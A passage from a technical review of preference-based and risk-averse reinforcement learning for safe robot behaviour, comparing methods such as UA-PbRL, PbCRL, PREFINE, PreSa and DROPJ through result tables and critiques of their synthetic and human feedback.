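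A second network then learns an average and a spread for the reward at each step. To train it, the program draws rewards from the network, adjusts them to fit both the comparisons and the distribution of φ, and fits the network to the adjusted values. Finally, the agent learns the distribution of total returns and chooses actions to maximise the average of the worst 10% of returns, which corresponds to a λ of 0. This distribution combines reward uncertainty with chance in the environment, so the agent doesn't distinguish between them.

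In the gridworld and maze experiments, half of the recorded policies took a long, safe path, and half took a shorter path through a risky region where the agent's movements were partly random. The randomness made the risky journeys more varied, so the synthetic annotators compared each one less often. They preferred the risky path 60% of the time.

In one of the gridworlds, the learned reward was about 0 in the risky cells, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. On the safe path it was mostly about −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The risky path therefore had a higher average reward but much more uncertainty, and the agent took the safe path. When the annotators preferred the risky path 70% or 80% of the time, the gap between the averages grew, but the gap between the standard deviations hardly changed. Xu and colleagues did not count violations in the gridworlds.

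They did in three mazes and two robot tasks, where each time step in the risky region was a violation. The table compares UA-PbRL with a standard method that fits a single reward and maximises the average return. Each pair of numbers gives the average over 100 episodes and the average over the worst ten:

| Task | Standard: return | UA-PbRL: return | Standard: violations | UA-PbRL: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
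| Maze 1 | 31 / −60 | 33 / −17 | 273 / 451 | 86 / 187 |
| Maze 2 | 63 / 42 | 65 / 53 | 121 / 150 | 5 / 51 |
| Maze 3 | 64 / 23 | 70 / 49 | 71 / 168 | 28 / 118 |
| Ant | −1,815 / −3,092 | −1,896 / −2,215 | 58 / 219 | 22 / 125 |
| Swimmer | −2,822 / −4,513 | −2,913 / −3,498 | 333 / 563 | 114 / 176 |

UA-PbRL reduced average violations by 61% to 96%. It also had better worst-case returns in every task, though its average return was slightly lower in the two robot tasks. The results for the first and third mazes are uncertain, because the spread across the four training runs was as large as UA-PbRL's average violation count.

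Xu and colleagues also tested the method in the ant task with parts removed. Violations rose from 22 to 53 when the agent used the same kind of reward distribution but maximised the average return, and to 44 when it kept the cautious objective but had no information about how often annotators had compared each clip. When the agent considered only the worst 5% of returns, violations fell to 19, but the average return fell to −2,084.

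The synthetic annotators in these experiments favoured riskier behaviour. In the robot tasks, when two clips had similar returns, the annotator chose the one with more steps in the risky region. UA-PbRL became safer by avoiding behaviour whose reward was uncertain. It can't have learned risk aversion from these annotators. A low violation count is therefore not enough to show that an agent has learned a person's risk aversion.

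Xu and colleagues ran four further tasks with comparisons by real people, using a simulated two-legged cheetah and a simulated walker. A violation meant running too fast or tilting too far, and each one carried a 10% chance of a large penalty. Average violations on the walker's two tasks fell from 46 to 0 and from 56 to 13, and on the cheetah's two tasks from 83 to 17 and from 106 to 49. The worst-tenth averages also fell, to between 0 and 91. But the comparisons came from a public dataset for the original tasks, which have no such penalties, so these people were not judging that risk either.

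The method worked here because dangerous behaviour was rare or unusually varied in the data. If most of the recorded robots had driven through a hazard and only a few had gone around it, the safe route would have been the uncertain one, and by avoiding uncertainty, the agent could have driven into the hazard.

### Standing still, missing hazards and lost information

Critics object that worst-case planning can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Suppose the long route is closed, and the agent assigns a 1% probability to an h of 2,000 and 9% to an h of 200. Under the worst candidate, the short route returns −54 and standing still for eight steps returns −8, so a pure worst-case agent stays where it is. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* calls this behaviour "blindness to success" and reports that its more cautious agents stayed near the start. Brown and colleagues give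 the example of a self-driving car that never joins a busy motorway.

To address this, Brown and colleagues use CVaR and a λ above 0 instead of the single worst case. In the example, the short route's CVaR at 10% is 27, so the agent sets off even with λ at 0. The choice of λ is therefore a safety decision, and Brown and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety. A cautious agent may also avoid good things it hasn't seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid as if it were lava.

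Caution also can't protect against a hazard that none of the candidates includes. Suppose the long route in the three-penalty example passes a vase that the robot always knocks over, and no candidate penalizes breaking it. With λ at 0.5, the robot takes the long route to avoid a 5% chance of a slip and breaks a vase in every episode. If the benchmark counts each broken vase as a violation, caution raises the violations from 5 to 100 per 100 episodes.

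Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least one candidate reward that resembles the true one, and that a weighted sum of a cell's red, green and blue values probably couldn't represent a penalty for lava. The method of Ellis and colleagues needs a mud detector, even though the robot never saw mud in training. A wider set of candidate rewards would help, but it would also give the agent more reasons to stand still.

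A third problem is that an agent may learn little about the things it avoids. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that had to learn how a nearby person moves. A risk-averse robot kept its distance and hardly affected the person's movements, so it predicted them well during the run, but its model did worse in new situations. A robot that sought out uncertainty learned the best model, but a safety controller had to intervene about 20 times per 100 steps, compared with about once for the risk-averse robot. When the person's movements did not depend on the robot, it learned equally well with every strategy.

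Pandya and Liu studied uncertainty about movement, but the same problem can arise with uncertainty about rewards. If the agent always takes the long route and the person compares only the agent's own clips, nobody sees a slip and the estimate of h never improves. The agent then keeps taking the detour forever, and its violation count of zero does not show that anything is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Answers to questions about recorded or imagined clips, like the one about 100 wasted steps, can supply the missing information without another slip.

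## Learning the safety cost itself from comparisons

Most of the methods so far combine danger and progress in a single learned reward, so the agent commits a violation whenever it gains enough progress by it. An alternative is to learn a separate cost from people's judgements, then train the agent to keep the average cost below a limit. In the route example, suppose people accept at most two slips per 100 episodes. The agent then has to recognise slips and keep their average at or below 0.02 per episode, for example by taking the short route 40% of the time, which it can do without a value for h.

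The agent can learn the safety cost from an annotator who either picks the safer of two episodes, regardless of task performance, or labels a single episode safe or unsafe. Comparisons alone can't set the limit on acceptable cost, because an annotator who judges an episode with 30 violations safer than one with 40 may find both acceptable or both unacceptable.

### A correct ranking with the wrong average

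Li and colleagues use both kinds of answer in a method called PbCRL (preference-based constrained reinforcement learning). They adapt the Bradley–Terry model to costs:

P(A judged safer than B) = σ(Ĉ(B) − Ĉ(A))

P(A labelled safe) = σ(−Ĉ(A))

Here Ĉ is the learned total cost of an episode. The second formula treats a label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0. The agent therefore trains under the constraint that the average Ĉ is at most 0, without ever seeing the true cost or threshold.

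The weakness is that a constraint depends on the average cost, while comparisons and labels depend only on order. Suppose the true threshold is 25, and a policy has a cost of 10 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth. Its average cost is 29, so it breaks the constraint. Now suppose the learned cost is −1 for each of the nine episodes and 5 for the tenth. These costs rank every pair correctly and match every label, but their average is −0.4, which satisfies the agent's constraint. The learned cost of the tenth episode would have to exceed 9 for the agent's constraint to be broken, as the true one is.

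At a learned cost of 5, the model already gives the bad episode a 99.3% chance of being labeled "unsafe", so raising the cost further barely improves the fit to the answers.

Li and colleagues argue that such lopsided distributions are typical because unsafe events cascade. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position a moment later, so a few episodes accumulate very high costs. In their plot of 5,000 episodes from the Goal task, the true costs had a long tail and averaged above the threshold, while the standard Bradley–Terry estimates were roughly symmetric and averaged below it.

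### The dead zone

PbCRL's main correction is a positive number δ, which Li and colleagues call a dead zone. It changes the formula for unsafe episodes to

P(A labelled unsafe) = σ(Ĉ(A) − δ)

With δ at 1, an unsafe episode with a learned cost of 2 gets a 73% chance of its correct label instead of 88%, so training raises its cost for longer.

Li and colleagues prove that, at every step of training, an unsafe episode has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. The proof assumes that each episode's cost is updated separately, from the same starting value. Under those conditions the increase is at most δ, however bad the episode is. In the example above, a δ of 1 would raise the bad episode's cost from 5 to at most 6, still below 9. In practice one neural network estimates all the costs together, so the effect could be larger, but the proof doesn't establish that the learned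 average is correct.

A second addition rewards the network for spreading out its cost estimates, because nearly equal costs give the agent little to learn from. Without this addition, the average cost on Goal halfway through training was 24.8 instead of 18.4, and the final return was 20.7 instead of 23.4. Giving it ten times the usual weight made training unstable and cut the final return to 6.5.

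The annotator answers 18,000 queries about stored episodes before the agent starts learning, and 2,000 more about the agent's own episodes as it learns. During learning, the program also adjusts δ by comparing the share of new episodes whose learned cost is above 0 to the share that the annotator labels unsafe. If the learned cost is above 0 for 10% of episodes but the annotator labels 20% unsafe, the model underestimates the danger, and δ should rise.

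This recalibration compares shares rather than averages, so it would not change the example, where the model and the annotator both flag one episode in ten. In the experiments, though, adding the second stage lowered the average cost below the threshold on both tasks. Compared with using stored episodes alone, the cost fell from 22.70 to 18.50 on Goal, where the threshold was 20, and from 37.48 to 34.86 on Push, where it was 35. The new labels also improve the cost network directly, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adjusting δ.

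### Goal, Push and Button

The main comparison used the Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium, with five training runs per method. Each cell gives the return and then the true average cost:

| Method | Goal, threshold 20 | Push, threshold 35 | Button, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost | 23.50 / 20.70 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 8.96 / 38.25 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 / 18.50 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 8.73 / 37.51 |
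| Standard Bradley–Terry | 24.26 / 26.97 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 9.01 / 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 / 8.20 | 1.07 / 20.05 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

The Button results show the problem with averages. Under the standard model, the agent's average learned cost was −0.51, within its constraint, while its true cost was nearly 11 above the threshold. The standard model judged episodes slightly more accurately than PbCRL's, at 82% against 80%, but produced a policy with more violations.

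RLSF, an earlier method by Reddy Chirra and colleagues, learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step and uses the true threshold. On Button it had by far the fewest violations, but its negative return means the robot achieved nothing useful. Its learned cost averaged 78, while the true cost was 4.26. Because the learned cost exceeded the threshold of 40, the penalty for danger kept rising. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to feedback that covered whole episodes. RLSF is known to do worse with long stretches of behaviour, so this comparison tests it under unfavourable conditions.

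On Goal and Button, PbCRL comes close to the agent trained on the true cost. On Push, its return is a third lower at almost the same cost, so its learned cost apparently penalised some useful behaviour that the true cost does not. The results also depend on the thresholds. When Li and colleagues set them all to 20, PbCRL's return fell to about 1.8 on both Push and Button, and even the agent trained on the true cost reached only 1.81 on Push and 2.62 on Button.

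The correction isn't always needed. In the two-legged walker's speed task, the standard model had a cost of 4.91, below the threshold of 5, and a higher return than PbCRL. In the cheetah and humanoid tasks, the standard model exceeded the limit by less than one violation per episode. Breaking a speed limit probably leads to fewer further violations than hitting an obstacle does.

Changing δ before training shows what the dead zone contributes:

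| δ | Goal: return / cost | Push: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 / 28.05 | 4.15 / 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 24.79 / 27.46 | 3.81 / 40.26 |
| 1 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| 2 | 22.51 / 16.49 | 2.96 / 30.91 |

A larger δ reduces violations and usually lowers the return somewhat, as a higher estimate of h does. Li and colleagues prefer a δ of 1 because it brings the learned distribution of costs closest to the true one. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much rearranging it would take to turn one distribution into the other. But calculating it requires the true cost, which a designer who needs this method wouldn't have.

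Mistakes in the comparisons weaken the correction. With 10% noise on Goal, the distance rose from 16.8 to 36.8, close to the 38.9 of a model with no dead zone. At 30% it was 82.8, slightly worse than the standard model's 79.6. Li and colleagues reported only distances for this test, so the effect on violations is unknown.

### PREFINE and PreSa

Other researchers leave out the cost model and use safety judgements to change the policy directly. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that copies recorded high-reward behaviour regardless of its cost, then selects 100 safe episodes with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones. At each state in these episodes, it draws an alternative action from the current policy. It trains the policy to favour the recorded action in safe episodes and the alternative in unsafe ones.

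The training formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for language models. For a favoured action a⁺ and a disfavoured action a⁻ in state s, it increases

log[π(a⁺|s)/π₀(a⁺|s)] − log[π(a⁻|s)/π₀(a⁻|s)]

where π is the new policy and π₀ the original one. A further term keeps the policy close to the recorded safe behaviour.

The alternative action is often no worse than the recorded one. In the cheetah's speed task, Verma and colleagues found contradictory safety labels in about 70% of pairs early in training and 62% later. For the walker, the share fell from 54% to 38%. The imitation term limits the harm from these labels. Without it, violations fell even further, but the return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

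They tested PREFINE on 12 tasks, dividing each cost by its threshold. The last row averages their results for all 12:

| Task | Original policy: reward / cost | PREFINE: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.93 / 8.04 | 0.93 / 0.13 |
| Point robot, Goal | 0.64 / 2.82 | 0.40 / 0.24 |
| Ball, Run | 0.95 / 3.88 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Car, Circle | 0.97 / 4.58 | 0.54 / 1.23 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 0.87 / 5.65 | 0.65 / 0.36 |

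PREFINE cut costs by between 73% and more than 99% on the individual tasks, which is better than the reduction in violations of more than 60% that Verma and colleagues claim. But the average reward fell by about a quarter, so their claim that the original performance was preserved is too generous. PREFINE still did much better than fitting the preferences without the imitation term, which left five tasks over the limit instead of one.

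In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) present PreSa, which uses comparisons only for task progress and a safe or unsafe label on each clip for safety. They argue that errors in a learned reward and a learned cost build up over long episodes, so they fit the policy directly to the comparisons and labels.

PreSa gives each clip a score, which is high if the new policy is more likely than the original one to take the actions in it. The logistic function converts the difference between this score and the average score into the probability of the label "safe". Training then looks for the policy that best explains the comparisons while keeping the average probability of the correct labels at or above a set level, such as 0.95. The average score serves as a reference point, an idea that Gong and colleagues took from prospect theory,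 but it doesn't model an annotator's attitude to risk.

PreSa's results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the main comparison, which used ten Safety Gym tasks, its average cost was 0.78 times the threshold. Over all 21 tasks, the average was 1.23 times the threshold, partly because the full set includes speed tasks for the hopper and the cheetah, where the costs were 5.89 and 4.11. PreSa exceeded the threshold on six of the 21. Copying the safe episodes, which requires the true cost to identify them, had a lower average cost of 0.75 and a higher reward. PreSa did better in two other suites, with average costs of 0.81 and 0.51.

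Gong and colleagues also added errors to each kind of feedback. Reversing 30% of the safety labels raised the cost from 0.09 to 1.49 in a task where a ball must run between boundaries, and from 0.72 to 1.41 in one where a drone flies in a circle. Reversing 30% of the comparisons slightly lowered the cost in both tasks. PreSa's safety came from the labels, so these results provide little evidence that people's comparisons reveal a dislike of danger.

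### Labels copied from the benchmark

In all of these experiments with simulated robots, a program supplied the answers, using the benchmark's own cost. An episode was unsafe if its total cost exceeded the threshold, and in PbCRL's comparisons the safer episode was the one with the lower total. After training, the researchers measured safety with the same cost. A low count therefore shows that the method recovered a known function from coarse answers about it. It doesn't show that people hold that function, or that their answers would reveal it. (The same applies to Lin and Brown's synthetic crowd.)

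Recovering the function is still an achievement. A method that can't do it from thousands of consistent answers is unlikely to do it from people's answers. These experiments test whether a learned cost captures the danger reflected in the answers and whether the policy then avoids that danger. By design, they assume that the annotator objects to exactly what the benchmark counts as violations.

People would be unlikely to produce these labels. On Goal, the program would label an episode safe if it had 19 unsafe steps and unsafe if it had 21, a difference nobody watching 1,000 steps could reliably detect. On Button, it would allow up to 40 unsafe steps because Li and colleagues set looser limits for harder tasks, not because people mind hazards less there.

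Gong and colleagues used three thresholds for each task, so the same clip could have different labels. In the ball-running task, about 4,000 of 20,000 clips were labeled safe at a threshold of 10 and about 8,000 at a threshold of 40, so changing the threshold from 10 to 40 changed about a fifth of the labels.

Li and colleagues even used the true cost to collect their data, since the stored episodes came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which trains on that cost. When nobody can write the cost down, no such agent can be trained, and the available episodes might include far fewer examples close to the limit. Verma and colleagues argue that people find it easier to say which of two drives is safer than to give one a score of 7.3 out of 10. That is plausible, but they didn't ask anyone to compare drives.

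The programs also evaluated each episode by what happened in it, so their answers contain no risk aversion. They always followed the benchmark, whereas a person might disagree with it about the robot that leans gently on a pillar.

### Studies with real people

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. For each pair of clips, people judged which showed better progress, whether each was safe, and which was better overall. They made these judgements in separate sessions so that one would not influence another. People also judged the finished policies, without knowing which method had produced each drive. This avoids the circularity, since no programmed cost decided what was safe. The description of the experiment doesn't give the number of participants.

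| Method | Feedback used | Safe drives, intersection | Safe drives, U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy learning | Overall comparisons | 80% | 73% |
| PreSa | Task comparisons and safety labels | 87% | 83% |
| Separate reward and cost models | Task comparisons and safety feedback | 70% | 55% |

Each figure comes from ten drives for each of three training runs, so PreSa's lead over the method with overall comparisons is about five drives in 60, which chance could easily produce. PreSa also received three answers per pair instead of one, so any real advantage might come from having more feedback. The method with a separate cost model was the least safe in this test, and PreSa's lead over it is harder to attribute to chance.

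In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked people for the reason behind a preference. Their method, DROPJ, learns a simulator from recorded drives in a car-racing game. A person then drives in the simulator for about five minutes, sometimes dangerously on purpose, and answers questions about pairs of clips of that driving. The car plans its actions using the simulator and the reward learned from these answers. Like ReQueST, DROPJ avoids new unsafe driving in the game during training, but the person's five minutes of driving replace about four hours of waiting for the computer to generate clips.

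The person first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, it is preferred with a target probability of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, which gets a target of 0.75. The program then fits a single reward to these targets. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas a target of 1 pushes the difference up without limit. Safety therefore tends to count for more than driving fast. If both clips are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish a brief touch of the grass from a long drive across it.

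Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this against ordinary comparisons that allowed ties, using 500 questions for each. Giving reasons added about half a second per question. Over ten test drives, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than the other car (p = 0.02) but also had a significantly lower return (p = 0.006). It slowed down for corners where the other car sometimes slid off. When the researchers narrowed the road, the DROPJ car still tried to stay on it, and on very sharp turns it sometimes stopped.

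Wrong answers did the most harm on questions that included an unsafe clip. On those questions, DROPJ partly tolerated error rates of up to 10% but failed above 15%. When both clips were safe, changing 60% of the answers left DROPJ's time on the grass near its minimum.

DROPJ's human evidence comes from only one main labeller and a second who answered all the DROPJ questions again. The statistical tests compare the best model of each kind, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with other labellers or repeated training. The researchers decided in advance that driving on the grass was the unsafe event, and labellers followed a protocol with examples. The experiment shows that a person can pass on this rule through short answers and that the car then follows it more closely, but it didn't test what drivers would have called unsafe without the protocol.

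*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) used a larger group of participants. Its method lets a robot learn about side effects by choosing whether to ask a person for approval of an action, a correction, a demonstration, or a choice between two actions. The robot groups similar states and asks more often about groups where its predictions have been wrong. It then favours the type of question that has yielded the most information for the effort involved, allowing for the chance that the person won't answer. A classifier learns to label each action harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10.

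Comparisons need safety labels because a choice between two actions doesn't show whether either one is safe. The program marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as severely harmful. If both actions are safe, the person picks one at random, and the program learns a severe penalty for a harmless action. If both are dangerous, it learns that one of them is acceptable. Approvals and corrections can fix these mistakes, which is one reason to mix feedback formats.

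In three simulated tasks with synthetic feedback, the method's average penalties were similar to or lower than the alternatives'. One task was a version of Push in which the robot could avoid the harm completely by taking one extra step to wrap the box. The researchers then ran two pilots, one with 12 people in a simulated gridworld and one with 10 people and a real robot arm, followed by a main study with 30 people and the arm.

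In the main study, the arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid white box to two bins without hitting objects on a table. Each participant taught the arm under four conditions: the full method, a version that picked states at random, a version that asked only for demonstrations, and an earlier method. The researchers report that choosing both the states and the type of question helped the arm learn faster.

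The researchers defined harm in advance for this study too. Hitting a fragile object with the toy was mild, while hitting one with the white box was severe. After the second pilot, they added example movements to the instructions, showing which behaviour was safe and which had side effects. The robot could therefore learn from the participants' answers a rule that they had just been taught, but those answers are weak evidence of what the 30 people would have objected to on their own.
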